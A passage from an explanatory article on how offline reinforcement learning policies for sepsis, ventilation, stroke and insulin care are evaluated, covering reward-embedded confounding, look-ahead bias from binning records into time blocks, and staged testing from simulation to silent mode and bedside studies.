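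Murray and colleagues found the apparent benefit larger than they would expect from randomized trials of vasopressin and similar drugs. Together, those trials give a risk ratio of 0.95, with an interval from 0.87 to 1.04. A ratio of about 0.90 is within that interval, and the trials did not test this policy's timing, so they do not contradict OVISS. Kalimouttou and colleagues concluded that following the policy "was associated with reduced mortality". They acknowledged that confounding might have obscured the true effects and called for randomized trials before bedside use.

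### VentPilot and days without a ventilator

In October 2026, a team from Seoul National University Hospital, the Mayo Clinic and other institutions published VentPilot, which recommends ventilator settings. It learned from past records and from the preferences of intensive-care doctors. According to *VentPilot’s ventilator-free days were an association. What would make them a benefit?* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026), an essay by the researcher Azra Bihorac, the developers trained it on data from 3,002 adults, then validated it internally on 283 in Seoul and externally on 1,011 at the Mayo Clinic.

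In a weighted comparison, patients whose care more closely resembled VentPilot's advice had 5.0 more ventilator-free days in Seoul and 3.1 more at the Mayo Clinic. A separate analysis, fitted Q evaluation (FQE), estimated that VentPilot would earn a higher total reward than the doctors.

A patient recovering steadily usually needs only small, predictable changes to the ventilator. Doctors and a learned policy are likely to agree about these, and the patient will soon breathe without the machine. A patient with deteriorating lungs may need unusual settings that VentPilot would not recommend. Weighting can correct for this difference between patients as far as the records show who was deteriorating. But Bihorac points out that doctors may have chosen a setting because of a change the data captured poorly.

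VentPilot's developers acknowledge the limits of a retrospective study and call for clinical evaluation of its safety, usability and effects. Bihorac, whose own group works on similar methods, thinks the results are promising enough to justify that evaluation.

### A gain that shrank when prognosis was removed

Confounding can also affect FQE, even though FQE does not compare patients by whether their treatment agreed with the learned policy. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, Kihun Rhee's August 2026 stroke registry study, shows how an apparently significant gain can depend on how researchers define the reward.

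The registry covers 20 South Korean hospitals, and Rhee focused on 44,894 patients treated after national guidelines changed in 2018. The policy chooses among six combinations of drugs that prevent blood clots and lower cholesterol, once in the acute phase and again at discharge. The final reward depends mainly on disability three months after the stroke, rated on the modified Rankin scale from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death).

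Rhee used five families of algorithms and 14 reward designs but did not test every combination. The families were conservative Q-learning (CQL), two other offline reinforcement learning methods, a sequence model and plain imitation of doctors. Rhee first compared all five on an earlier version of the data, using the same reward for each. None showed an improvement, and one scored below the doctors. Rhee ran only CQL on the 44,894 patients.

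The effective sample size was 0.21 percent, which made weighting-based estimates useless, so Rhee relied on FQE. The table shows the estimated gain over the doctors' care, in units of reward.

| Reward | Estimated gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +0.0069 | +0.0001 to +0.0140 |
| Standard, with a penalty for early deterioration | +0.0101 | +0.0058 to +0.0145 |
| Prognosis removed from the final outcome, penalty unchanged | −0.0065 | −0.0111 to −0.0019 |
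| Prognosis removed from both | +0.0025 | −0.0024 to +0.0075 |

The standard reward gave a barely significant gain (p = 0.048). Adding a penalty for patients who got markedly worse within 72 hours made the result look much stronger (p = 0.0002). A research group that stopped at this result could have reported a clear improvement over doctors. When Rhee removed baseline prognosis from both parts of the reward, the gain was small and no longer significant (p = 0.291).

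Even the largest gain in the table is equivalent to about 0.06 points on the seven-point Rankin scale. Rhee takes a full point as the smallest difference that matters to patients.

### How a reward can carry severity

A patient's condition three months after a stroke depends heavily on how severe the stroke was. In an invented example, patients with mild strokes end up with a Rankin score of 1 and patients with severe strokes with a score of 4, whichever drug they take. If the reward is the score divided by −6, the two groups get rewards of about −0.17 and −0.67. Suppose 80 percent of the patients on drug A had mild strokes and 80 percent of those on drug B had severe ones. The average reward is then about −0.27 for A and −0.57 for B, even though the drugs are equally good.

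A network will rate A above B unless it can perfectly separate mild from severe strokes, in which case it would find no difference between the drugs. A policy trained on the imperfect network's ratings will recommend A more often, and FQE may repeat the error. Rhee calls this *reward-embedded confounding*.

To test for it, Rhee trained a separate model to predict each patient's Rankin score from 743 items recorded before treatment. Rhee then replaced the actual score in the reward with the difference between the actual and predicted scores. In the invented example, every patient's score matches the prediction, so the adjusted reward is zero for everyone and A no longer has an advantage. In the real data, the correlation between the reward and stroke severity at admission fell from −0.52 to −0.05. Rhee adjusted the penalty for early deterioration in the same way.

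The adjustment should not remove a real improvement. If f is the part of the reward predicted from a patient's condition at admission, then for any fixed policy

$$J_{r-f}(\pi) - J_{r-f}(\pi_b) = J_r(\pi) - J_r(\pi_b)$$

Both policies start with the same patients, so subtracting f changes the two policies' values by the same amount. If the estimated gain shrinks anyway, part of the original gain was probably due to differences in patients' prognosis rather than treatment.

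Other explanations are possible because each reward led to a new policy. The adjusted reward also leaves out the standard reward's extra penalty for death and its bonus for near-complete recovery. Removing prognosis from the final outcome alone pushed the estimate well below zero, which is hard to interpret as the policy's true effect.

A second comparison is cleaner because its two final rewards differ only in whether they subtract the predicted outcome. Among 35,744 patients with a Rankin score one year after the stroke, the gain was +0.0133 with the unadjusted score (p = 0.001) and −0.0004 when the predicted outcome was subtracted (p = 0.843).

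Rhee also checked the result without reinforcement learning, by predicting each patient's outcome with and without a statin, a cholesterol-lowering drug. Removing the effect of prognosis reduced the apparent benefit of statins by 75 percent. Among patients for whom either choice was reasonably likely, the reduction was 90 percent. A direct analysis of second strokes found no significant reduction in ischemic strokes, the kind caused by a blocked artery, for any of the treatments compared.

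### Why the E-value gave a false sense of security

The largest gain had an E-value of 18.37, so a factor missing from the records would need to be very strong to explain it away. The E-value doesn't cover the severity of the stroke, which was in the records and distorted the estimate through the reward. When prognosis inflates an estimate, it also raises the E-value, which made this wrong result look more reliable.

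The way Rhee calculated the figure exaggerates it further. A difference in reward is not a risk ratio, so Rhee converted it with the formula

$$RR = e^{|\Delta|/\text{SE}}$$

where Δ is the estimated gain and SE its standard error. The result depends on how precise the estimate is, not just on the size of the gain. A gain of about 2.2 standard errors becomes a risk ratio of 9.4. When Rhee treated all 15 evaluation runs as independent, which makes the standard error smaller, the E-value rose to 302 with no change in the gain. Rhee describes the conversion as non-standard. The figure of 18.37 is therefore not comparable with the 1.46 in OVISS, and a very large E-value should prompt readers to ask how the researchers obtained it.

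### What the stroke study leaves open

Rhee presents the adjustment as a diagnostic test, not as an estimate of what the policy would do for patients. The prediction model may capture some of the drugs' real effect along with prognosis, because doctors choose drugs partly from the same information the model uses. Rhee puts this loss at no more than 27 percent of the effect. With prognosis removed from the final outcome and no penalty for deterioration, the estimated gain is +0.0033. Correcting for a 27 percent loss would raise it to about +0.0045, which is still very small.

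The data come from one country and from large specialist hospitals that follow guidelines closely, which leaves a policy little room to improve care. Nearly all the recorded features were the same at both decisions, so the study barely tested sequential treatment. About 4,900 patients had no three-month Rankin score, and their strokes had been more severe on average. The study could also have missed a very small benefit. Its results give little reason to doubt that offline reinforcement learning could help in other conditions, but they are a good reason to check whether a reported gain remains after adjusting for prognosis.

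### What other hospitals can reveal

Testing a policy at other hospitals helps show whether it learned chance patterns in the original data or depends on local ways of recording care. Such testing does not remove confounding that the hospitals share. If 100 hospitals give the useless drug mainly to their sickest patients, the drug will look harmful in all 100 sets of records. Records from Hospital B would reveal the error, because its doctors give the drug mainly to healthier patients.

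For this reason, testing at hospitals with different treatment habits is more informative than testing at many similar ones. OVISS had some of this variation. Doctors in the University of Pittsburgh's hospital system typically started vasopressin at a norepinephrine dose of 0.6 micrograms per kilogram per minute, compared with 0.14 in the California hospitals. Kalimouttou and colleagues found similar associations with mortality in their external data sets, which makes a purely local explanation less likely. But late antibiotics are dangerous at any hospital, and the study could not adjust for them in any of the data sets.

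The 3.1-day difference at the Mayo Clinic makes it less likely that VentPilot's 5.0-day difference in Seoul was pure chance, but it doesn't rule out confounding. If doctors at both hospitals find it easier to match VentPilot's advice when patients are recovering, both results will be too favorable.

Comparisons between hospitals can be confounded too. In the stroke registry, the estimated gain was larger at hospitals where doctors agreed less with the policy, with a correlation of −0.50. After Rhee removed prognosis from the reward, the correlation was only −0.03, so the original pattern is weak evidence that these hospitals had the most to learn from the policy.

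The choice of hospitals also affects the result. Komorowski and colleagues found more than 10,000 different text labels for norepinephrine prescriptions in their external database and excluded every hospital whose data they doubted. This was sensible, but it means they tested the AI Clinician only at hospitals with good records. A hospital with worse records might give the policy wrong information about its patients.

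Practice also changes over time. A policy that Rhee trained on stroke patients from before the 2018 guidelines agreed with only 65 percent of doctors' later decisions. A policy learned from older records may recommend care that doctors have since abandoned for good reasons, though the disagreement does not show which treatments were better.

Random assignment deals with confounding directly, even at a single hospital. If chance decides whether a patient's team sees the policy's advice, severely ill patients are equally likely to be in either group, whether or not anyone recorded how ill they were.

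## Timing errors that training and evaluation share

Confounding starts with the way doctors choose treatments. Researchers can add to it when they convert hospital records into the regular time steps that a learning program needs. If they prepare the training data and the test data in the same way, the evaluation will contain the same error.

### Why researchers cut records into blocks

A hospital record is a list of events, each with a time. Nurses may note blood pressure every few minutes in a crisis and once an hour afterwards, and doctors change a dose whenever they think it necessary. Most learning programs, however, assume that decisions come at regular intervals. Researchers therefore *resample* or *bin* the record, which means they divide each stay into blocks of equal length, summarize the measurements in each block and combine its treatments into one action.

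*The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, by Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), found that 43 of the 50 healthcare studies it reviewed had resampled their data. Of the other seven, three had data that were already regular, and three treated irregular visits as evenly spaced. Only one, on dosing the blood thinner warfarin, modeled the real intervals.

Reinforcement learning studies of sepsis treatment usually divide patient records into four-hour blocks. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2026) lists 13 earlier studies, ten of which used only four-hour blocks. Sun and Tang trace the convention to the AI Clinician.

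### One patient, hour by hour

Take an invented patient whose doctors want to keep the mean arterial pressure at 65 or above.

| Block | Hourly readings (mm Hg) | Average | Vasopressor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours 0–3 | 72, 71, 70, 71 | 71 | None |
| Hours 4–7 | 52, 70, 74, 76 | 68 | Started ten minutes after the reading of 52 |
| Hours 8–11 | 76, 75, 75, 74 | 75 | Continued |

The pressure collapsed at hour 4, a doctor started the drug, and an hour later the pressure was back to 70.

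Suppose a researcher pairs each block's treatment with the same block's measurements. The state for the second block is then an average pressure of 68. Three of the four readings in that average came after the drug started, so the state that supposedly led to the treatment already includes its effect. The doctor seems to have given a vasopressor to someone with an acceptable pressure, when the pressure at hour 4 was actually 52. This error is called *look-ahead bias* because the program trains on information that nobody has when the decision is due.

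In data arranged like this, a block average near 52 comes mainly from patients whose blood pressure stayed low for hours because a vasopressor failed or nobody gave one. Many of them probably died, so a program could easily conclude that vasopressors do little good at that pressure, even though the drug worked within an hour in this patient.

The usual correction is to take the measurements from the previous block. Sun and Tang do this, citing earlier work by Tang and colleagues. The state summarizes everything up to the end of one block, and the action is the treatment in the next, so the state cannot include any later readings. But the invented patient's state is now 71, the treatment is a vasopressor and the next state is 68, so the collapse that prompted the drug appears to follow it.

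| How the record is arranged | Pressure before the drug | Pressure after | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real order, one hour apart | 52 | 70 | Up 18 |
| Measurements from the same block | 68 | 75 | Up 7 |
| Measurements from the block before | 71 | 68 | Down 3 |

A learning program scores a treatment partly by the patient's next state, so the last arrangement lowers the score of a drug that may have saved the patient's life.

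Combining the treatments also loses information. Sun and Tang record the highest vasopressor dose in each four-hour block, so a drug started ten minutes before the block ends looks the same as one given throughout.

### How often the order is reversed

Frost and colleagues counted these reversals in the records of 12,238 intensive-care patients on continuous insulin. They found 39,342 pairs in which a blood sugar reading above 180 milligrams per deciliter was followed by an increase in insulin, with a median delay of 14 minutes, and 2,049 in which a reading below 70 was followed by a reduction, with a median delay of 8 minutes.

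They then divided the records into blocks of one to four hours and applied the usual correction, which takes measurements from the preceding block. In more than 70 percent of the pairs, the reading and the doctor's response fell in the same block, so the reading looked like a result of the insulin change. The share rose as the blocks got longer.

Even one-hour blocks do badly because they usually put a reading and the doctor's response to it in the same block. If the doctor responds after 14 minutes, this happens about 77 percent of the time, whenever the reading comes in the first 46 minutes of the hour. For a four-hour block the figure is 94 percent. Blocks would have to be shorter than 28 minutes for the reading to fall in an earlier block than the response more than half the time.

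The blocks also hid many dangerously high or low blood sugar readings, since readings of 50 and 150 average to a normal 100. They often merged two or more insulin adjustments into one.

### A confounder that the hospital did record

*Discretizing Logged Interaction Data Biases Learning for Decision-Making* (Schulam, 2018) describes the bias from binning as a form of confounding. In the invented example, the reading of 52 affected both the doctor's decision and the patient's chances, but the binned state contains only the value 71. The hospital had recorded this confounder, but the researcher removed it by binning the data. Weighting methods cannot correct for it because they adjust only for what the state contains.

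Adding more patients would not restore it either, as Lee and colleagues showed, and the resulting uncertainty can be very large.

Suppose that 1,000 patients each have an average pressure of 71 in one block, and that the pressure of 200 of them then collapses. Doctors give a vasopressor to 160 of those 200 and to 160 of the other 800. Half of the 320 treated patients survive, but the blocks do not show whether the survivors' pressure had collapsed. A researcher wants to know what percentage of the 1,000 would survive under a policy that treats them all. The answer is 80 percent if every survivor's pressure had held steady, and 20 percent if every survivor's pressure had collapsed.

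Lee and colleagues derive a formula for the widest range that merged records can leave open for a single decision. At these treatment rates, the formula also gives 60 percentage points. Medical knowledge would rule out the extremes, since patients in collapse rarely do better than stable ones.

### Altered and unaltered timing in a simulated trial

Counting reversals does not show how much harm they do, so Frost and colleagues trained policies on altered and unaltered versions of the same data and tested the policies in a diabetes simulator. The FDA accepts this simulator in place of animal studies for some devices.

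The simulator had 30 virtual patients with type 1 diabetes: 18 for training, six for validation and six for testing. A policy set the rate of an insulin infusion for up to 48 hours. Each decision lasted for a random period between ten minutes and two hours, to imitate the irregular timing of real care. The training records came from a program that stood in for a competent but imperfect doctor. It had learned by trial and error in the simulator, and the researchers stopped its training at 70 to 80 percent of its best performance.

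The researchers prepared these records in four ways. The first version kept the real intervals. The second divided every decision into ten-minute steps and treated each step as a new decision. The other two used blocks of two and four hours, with measurements from the preceding block. They used each version to train two offline learning methods, conservative Q-learning (CQL) and implicit Q-learning, and a network that only imitated the stand-in doctor. They repeated each combination of version and method 50 times with different random seeds.

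They also estimated each policy's value with fitted Q evaluation (FQE), which works backward through the records to predict future reward. The baseline in the table is the stand-in doctor's performance.

| Training records | Performance in the simulator | FQE estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Real intervals | Both learning methods well above the baseline | Fairly accurate |
| Ten-minute steps | Modest gain for implicit Q-learning, none for the others | Fairly accurate |
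| Two-hour blocks | No gain over the baseline | Far too high |
| Four-hour blocks | Below the baseline for every method | Far too high |

The policies trained on four-hour blocks did up to 60 percent worse than those trained on the real intervals. For policies from either block length, FQE predicted improvements of 1.5 to 3 times, but they only matched the baseline or fell below it. A research group with only the records would have had seemingly strong grounds for a clinical trial of a policy that was worse than current care.

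The imitation network does not search for high rewards, so overestimates cannot skew its choices. When it learned from two-hour or four-hour blocks, nearly all of its simulated patients still reached a blood sugar below 10 or above 600, even though the decisions it copied were reasonable in their original order. The simulation stopped when a patient reached either limit.

The experiment may exaggerate the damage. Frost and colleagues note that their simulated patients have only a few measurements, so losing detail may matter more than it would in a hospital. The timing of decisions was also random, whereas real doctors act sooner when a patient gets worse. The policies trained on four-hour blocks never ran at four-hour intervals, because the simulator required a decision at random intervals of up to two hours or, in a second version, every ten minutes. Some of the shortfall may come from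 this mismatch. A hospital could avoid it by consulting the policy only every four hours, but a patient whose blood pressure collapsed just after an update would then wait almost four hours for new advice.

### Three proposed causes

Frost and colleagues propose three overlapping explanations for the results.

Grouping patient records into blocks of time creates sequences of events that never happened. Averaging measurements within a block hides emergencies, and reversing the order of events makes treatments look like causes of the problems they were meant to solve. Learning methods then search for the treatments that earn the most reward in this inaccurate record.

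The second error concerns the time between decisions. A policy trained on ten-minute steps may choose a high insulin infusion rate because it has learned that it can always correct the rate ten minutes later. If the next decision comes two hours later, the patient will have received twelve times as much insulin as they would have in ten minutes.

The third problem is that errors accumulate. Splitting a two-hour infusion into twelve decisions gives the policy twelve chances to make a mistake that puts the patient in a state unlike those in its training data. Frost and colleagues suspect that this is why the ten-minute policies did poorly even when the simulator actually required a decision every ten minutes.

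Only the first cause, the blocks, distorted the evaluation as well as the policies. The ten-minute version contained no averages or reversals, and FQE correctly rated its policies as mediocre.

### Keeping the real intervals

Frost and colleagues recommend training on decisions at the times when they occurred. This requires a small change to the usual mathematics, known as a *semi-Markov decision process*. The target for each estimate becomes

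$$y = r + \gamma^{\Delta t}\,\hat{V}(s')$$

Here Δt is the time until the next decision, r is the discounted reward collected during that time, and V̂(s′) is the estimated value of the state at the next decision. In the usual version, Δt is always 1. With a discount factor of 0.99 for every ten minutes, the later value is multiplied by 0.99 if the next decision comes after ten minutes, and by 0.99<sup>12</sup>, or about 0.89, if it comes after two hours. This lets the program distinguish a brief dose from a long one. Each state also contains what the doctor could have known at that moment.

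Before most of these studies could have used the simulator results as a warning, Fatemi, Wu and colleagues (2022) had already objected in *Semi-Markov Offline Reinforcement Learning for Healthcare* that researchers artificially reshape medical data to fit methods built for fixed intervals.

A program that uses real intervals can still make errors. Doctors check unstable patients more often, so shorter intervals are a sign of severity, and the program could mistake frequent decisions for a cause of death. The simulator could not test this because its intervals were random.

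### Shorter blocks for sepsis

A smaller change is to keep the blocks but shorten them. Sun and Tang compared blocks of one, two, four and eight hours on the records of 18,377 intensive-care stays, 5.9 percent of which ended in death. They kept the patients and methods the same and adjusted the fluid doses to the length of the block. They trained each policy on one block length and evaluated it on test records cut into each of the four. To evaluate an eight-hour policy on one-hour records, for example, they repeated its recommendation for eight steps.

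The reward was 100 for survival and 0 for death, with no discounting in the evaluation, so a policy's value is its estimated survival rate in percent. The doctors' value was 94.09. The table shows weighted importance sampling estimates for the more stable of two training set-ups, in which the model of the doctors' behavior stayed fixed.

| Blocks in the test records | Learned on 1 h | Learned on 2 h | Learned on 4 h | Learned on 8 h | Effective sample size |
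|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 95.82 | 96.26 | 97.58 | 93.33 | 26–50 |
| 2 hours | 93.48 | 95.16 | 91.35 | 91.80 | 45–81 |
| 4 hours | 94.87 | 94.87 | 94.92 | 94.37 | 144–163 |
| 8 hours | 94.12 | 94.13 | 92.66 | 94.06 | 306–341 |

Sun and Tang conclude that policies learned on one-hour and two-hour blocks did best overall in this set-up, but the advantage is slight and the confidence intervals within each row overlap. In the other set-up, where a neural network learned the doctors' behavior during training, no block length was consistently best.

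The evaluation itself changes more than one would like. Policies learned on four-hour blocks have an estimated mortality of 2.4 percent with one-hour test records and 8.7 percent with two-hour ones. (Sun and Tang selected a policy separately for each cell, so these may be two different policies.)

Shorter blocks put more decisions into each stay. As the last column shows, this reduces the effective sample size from around 12 percent to less than 2 percent in a test set of about 2,750 stays. Researchers who use shorter blocks to get a more faithful record therefore get a noisier estimate from weighting.

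Sun and Tang had no simulator, so they judged the policies only by estimates from past records, in which each state came from the preceding block. Frost and colleagues found most responses reversed under this arrangement, even with one-hour blocks. Sun and Tang's study is good evidence that block length affects the result, but it can't establish which length would save more patients.

### Why new patients do not expose the error

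A test set exposes results that were due to luck, but not timing errors, because the same code introduces them into every patient's record. The policy learns from the distorted sequences, and its recommendations then look good in the test set because the sequences there have the same distortion.

Frost and colleagues trained FQE on the 18 training patients and then applied it to records from the six test patients, which had not been used to train either the policy or FQE. The estimates were still far too high, because the researchers had cut the test records into the same blocks.

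Testing on records from other hospitals has the same limit. Komorowski and colleagues tested the AI Clinician on records from 128 outside hospitals, but they divided those records into four-hour blocks, as they had the original data, so the test could not have revealed an error that the blocks caused.

The timing of the predictions counted in an evaluation can make a model look better than it is. The Epic Sepsis Model only predicts sepsis, warning hospital staff when a patient may be developing it. University of Michigan researchers measured how well it ranked patients by risk, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The model scored 0.62 on predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis, but 0.47 on predictions made before the first sign of treatment, according to 2 Minute Medicine, a medical news site.

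Doctors often begin tests and treatment before a patient formally meets the criteria for sepsis, so the better score could partly reflect the doctors' suspicions. Donna Tjandra, one of the researchers, says in Smith's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors’ suspicions* that data collected after doctors have acted can make a model's performance "appear strong" without showing that it would help. The researchers found the problem by moving the cutoff to before the doctors had acted, and testing more patients with the old cutoff would not have revealed it.

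### Checks that could reveal a timing error

To find such an error, researchers need a comparison in which the timing differs from that of the training data. Several are possible without involving patients:

- *Compare the prepared data with the original times.* For each treatment, researchers can check that no measurement in the state came later, and count how often the reading that prompted the treatment ended up after it. For laboratory tests, the relevant time is when the doctor could see the result, which may be an hour or more after the nurse drew the blood.
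- *Replay past stays in order.* At each moment, the policy receives only what was known by then. If its advice differs from what it recommended on the prepared data, its training may have depended on later information.
- *Change the blocks.* Researchers can shorten them, or keep the length and start them an hour later. A policy's advice should not depend much on whether its blocks begin at noon or at one o'clock. The OVISS result on vasopressin lost its statistical significance when the researchers moved from one-hour to two-hour blocks.
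- *Look for impossible effects.* If the fitted values imply that vasopressors lower blood pressure or that insulin raises blood sugar, something is wrong. Ordinary confounding can produce the same pattern, so this check raises an alarm without identifying the cause.
- *Evaluate on records with their real intervals.* This is most useful for a policy trained on blocks, because the evaluation then no longer shares the policy's distortion.
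- *Run the policy in a simulator with irregular decisions.* Only this check compares the estimate with a known true value, but it depends on having a realistic simulator. Diabetes has one that regulators trust for some purposes. The sepsis simulator that Tang and Wiens used proceeds in regular steps, so it could not reveal this kind of error without changes.

The first two checks take some time but need only the original timestamps, so a group can do them before training any policy or trusting a good score. They are impossible if the group receives data already cut into blocks, without the original times.

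## From offline results to the first patients

A policy can pass every check on past records without having influenced anyone's care. Developers can then bring it closer to patients in stages, finding and fixing as many errors as possible in harmless tests before starting risky ones.

| Stage | Who is at risk | Errors it can catch | Errors it cannot catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Nobody | Advice that leads to trouble over many decisions | Anything the simulator itself gets wrong |
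| Expert review of hazardous cases | Nobody | Advice that experts recognize as dangerous | Harmful advice that looks sensible |
| Silent mode | Nobody's treatment changes, but there is some risk to privacy | Missing or late data, odd advice for today's patients | What would happen if doctors followed the advice |
| Advice a doctor may refuse | Patients whose doctors accept bad advice | Confusing displays, advice that doctors ignore or trust too much | A modest rise in deaths |
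| Small trial | A few closely watched patients | Practical failures, frequent serious harm | Rare harm, a modest rise in deaths |
| Randomized trial | Everyone assigned to the policy | Average harm or benefit, free of confounding | Very rare harm, changes in practice after the trial |

The later stages can overlap, because doctors in a trial can usually refuse the advice too.

The evidence ladder that Zhao published in September 2026 has six steps. Researchers first ask whether they have described the medical decision faithfully, then whether the records can support a comparison. Third, they estimate the policy's value, and fourth, they test whether the estimate holds under plausible changes, such as a different reward or mix of patients. The fifth step is prospective study, and the sixth is monitoring after launch.

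Most of the table falls within Zhao's fifth step, which runs from replay and simulation through silent deployment to controlled trials. In the sixth step, which comes after every row in the table, a hospital that has adopted a policy would keep tracking its recommendations, the patients' outcomes and how often doctors overrule it, and would withdraw or retest it if these changed markedly.

Zhao also stresses that the higher steps depend on the lower ones and do not replace them. For example, a policy rewarded for short hospital stays can learn to send patients home too early. It would then appear successful in a randomized trial that measured only length of stay.

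### Simulated patients

The most widely accepted simulated patients have type 1 diabetes and come from the UVA/Padova simulator, named after the universities of Virginia and Padua. Frost and colleagues used this simulator to study time blocks. *An Insulin Bolus Advisor for Type 1 Diabetes Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes the simulator's mathematical models of how the body regulates glucose, how it absorbs meals and injected insulin, and how the glucose sensor and insulin pump behave.

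In 2008 the FDA accepted the simulator as a substitute for animal tests of automated insulin delivery. The case for it was unusually strong. Its equations describe how glucose enters and leaves the blood after a meal, which physiologists had measured directly in people. The virtual patients also vary in their response to insulin roughly as real patients do, a range that a few laboratory animals cannot reproduce. Because insulin acts within hours, researchers can easily compare the simulator's predictions with real blood sugar readings.

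The FDA's decision was also limited. Developers could skip the animal studies, but they still had to test their devices on people.

Sepsis has no simulator of comparable standing, because nobody can write equations that reliably predict how an infection, several failing organs and two drugs will interact over days. Researchers instead learn simulated patients from hospital records. *MedGym* (Wang, Kawano and colleagues, 2026), a recent example, combines simplified physiological equations with a neural network that corrects them, and it can fit a separate model to each patient's record. Its sepsis version has six measurements and three treatment controls. Earlier simulators divided time into fixed blocks, but here time runs continuously, so a policy can choose when to act as well as what to do.

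One patient's record includes data only on the treatments that patient received. For any other treatment, the predictions of a model fitted to that record depend on the simplified equations and the network's extrapolation.

If developers train a policy in such a simulator and then test it there, the test cannot independently confirm that the policy works. Doctors at Hospital A, for example, gave the useless drug mainly to their sickest patients. A simulator built from those records without data on how ill the patients were would wrongly predict that the drug causes deaths. A policy trained in that simulator would learn to withhold the drug and would score well there for doing so. The same could happen even if the drug actually saved a few lives.

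Keeping some simulated patients out of training helps only partly. MedGym evaluates its shared policies on held-out patient models, which shows whether the policies have merely adapted to the quirks of the models they trained on. But the held-out models were built from the same kind of records with the same method, so they are likely to share the training models' systematic errors. This matters less for MedGym's main purpose, comparing learning methods under equal conditions. Finding out whether a policy is safe requires a simulator built from different evidence, or tests on real patients.

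Simulator results are more convincing as evidence against a policy than for it. If a dosing program repeatedly causes dangerously low blood sugar in virtual patients with diabetes, its developers have good reason to stop before a real patient uses it.

### Experts look for dangerous advice

The AI Clinician's developers used expert judgment to look for dangerous advice in their sepsis policy. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) applied a method from safety engineering in which a team names the hazards, checks the system against them, changes it and checks again. Clinical experts helped define four hazards, each a serious underdose or overdose, and the researchers then looked for them in 984,269 recorded decision points.

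| Hazard | Decision points with a patient in that condition | Share in which doctors took the hazardous action |
|---|---|---|
| No vasopressor and little or no fluid despite very low blood pressure | 29,089 | 54% |
| Maximum vasopressor dose despite high blood pressure | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| No fluid despite low blood pressure and signs of low blood volume | 661 | 54% |
| Maximum fluid dose despite adequate blood pressure and signs of excess fluid | 9,409 | 37% |

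The AI Clinician chose the hazardous action less often than the doctors in three of the four situations. In the third, where the records were scarcest, the difference was not statistically significant. The team then added a 30-point penalty for each hazardous action and retrained the policy. In total, doctors made 21,489 hazardous decisions, while the original policy recommended 20,079 and the retrained one 18,929.

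The penalty helped, but the "safe" version still gave hazardous advice almost 19,000 times. Zhao warns against relying only on large negative rewards for things a policy must never do, because reward gained elsewhere can outweigh the penalty. A fixed rule could block the maximum vasopressor dose for a patient with high blood pressure. Some patients need unusually high pressure, for instance after certain brain hemorrhages, so the rule might let a doctor authorize an exception.

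The comparison with doctors is also less favorable to the policy than it looks. Doctors most often left low blood pressure untreated in patients who were otherwise less ill, and may have done so deliberately. Festor and colleagues add that some patients near the end of life probably remained in the data despite efforts to exclude them. The policy's lower count of hazardous decisions therefore does not mean it would have given safer care.

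Festor and colleagues argue that making the policy safer only slightly reduced its performance, because its estimated value fell from 99.5 to 90, compared with 0 for the doctors. If the scale runs from −100 to +100, as in the original AI Clinician study, 0 means that about half the patients die and 99.5 means that almost none do. Neither death rate is believable for ordinary sepsis patients, so we can learn little from these estimates about how much the change would reduce performance.

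Such a review covers only the hazards that someone thinks of. The team mentions several that it left out, such as giving large amounts of fluid to patients with heart failure. Experts can also be wrong about what is hazardous. Before the FEAST trial, a panel might well have listed withholding a fluid bolus from a child in shock as a hazard, but the trial found that giving the bolus was more dangerous.

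Another way to review a policy is to check whether its advice resembles what doctors do. *Evaluating AI-based comprehensive clinical decision support for sepsis and ARDS* is the protocol for a "Clinician Turing Test" with 350 clinicians. They will read cases and try to tell an AI ventilator assistant's recommendations from real clinicians' decisions. The test should expose bizarre advice, but it favors systems that imitate ordinary care, and a policy that improved on ordinary care might be easier to identify as AI.

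### Running without being seen

In silent mode, a policy runs on current patients' data, but the treating team doesn't see its recommendations. Nobody's treatment changes, yet the test is more demanding than a replay of old records because the policy must make each recommendation before the outcome is known, using only the data that has arrived by then. If a laboratory result is an hour late, the policy has to run without it. Silent mode can therefore expose the kind of look-ahead bias that four-hour blocks introduce.

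While a policy runs silently, patients still receive the treatment their doctors choose, so the data lack the outcomes of any other treatment, just as past records do. Even after a year, the data might not include a single patient in the condition that following the policy's advice would have produced.

The AI Clinician was due to go through this stage in a study called XP1, which an ethics committee approved in January 2022. According to the official summary from Britain's Health Research Authority, *AI Clinician XP1*, the plan was to refine the system in simulation studies, run it in "shadow mode" in two hospital groups, and then show its recommendations to clinicians.

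The registry details reproduced by Syfrah (2022), a trial-listing site, show a target of 15 participants. Experienced intensive-care doctors would write down the doses they recommended before and after seeing the AI's, and rate the AI's doses from "certainly too low" to "certainly too high". The researchers would also record how much of the necessary data was available around the clock, and how often the system froze or responded late. Patients did not have to give consent, but those who had opted out of research use of their data were excluded.

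A later registry entry describes XP1 as showing off-duty doctors batches of patient data without names. This keeps the advice away from the treating team but is a weaker test of whether advice would arrive in time to be useful.

### The planned bedside study

In the next study, XP2, the AI Clinician would run in real time on bedside computers. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *AI Clinician XP2*, another registry listing, gives a target of 64 participants, including both patients and doctors, in four London intensive-care units. The study was meant to test whether the system could work in a busy unit, in preparation for a large randomized trial.

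The doctors would say whether the suggested dose seemed appropriate, whether they would change their prescription because of it, and whether they would intervene if a machine were about to give it automatically (Syfrah, 2023). The registry classes XP2 as observational, but a doctor who says they would change the prescription may then do so, so patients would bear some risk.

XP2 was supposed to run from February to June 2023, and XP1 to finish in August 2024. As of December 2026, no results from either study appear to have been published. Syfrah lists the status of both as unknown, with XP1 last updated in October 2023 and XP2 in February 2023, while ClinicalTrials.Veeva still lists XP2 as not yet enrolling. Researchers often neglect registry entries, so this does not show that the studies failed or never took place. But eight years after the AI Clinician was first published, there is no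 published evidence of how patients fare when doctors use it.

### Insulin doses for real patients

Learned policies for insulin have progressed further, partly because feedback is much faster. A doctor can see within hours whether a dose was too high or too low, and often correct it.

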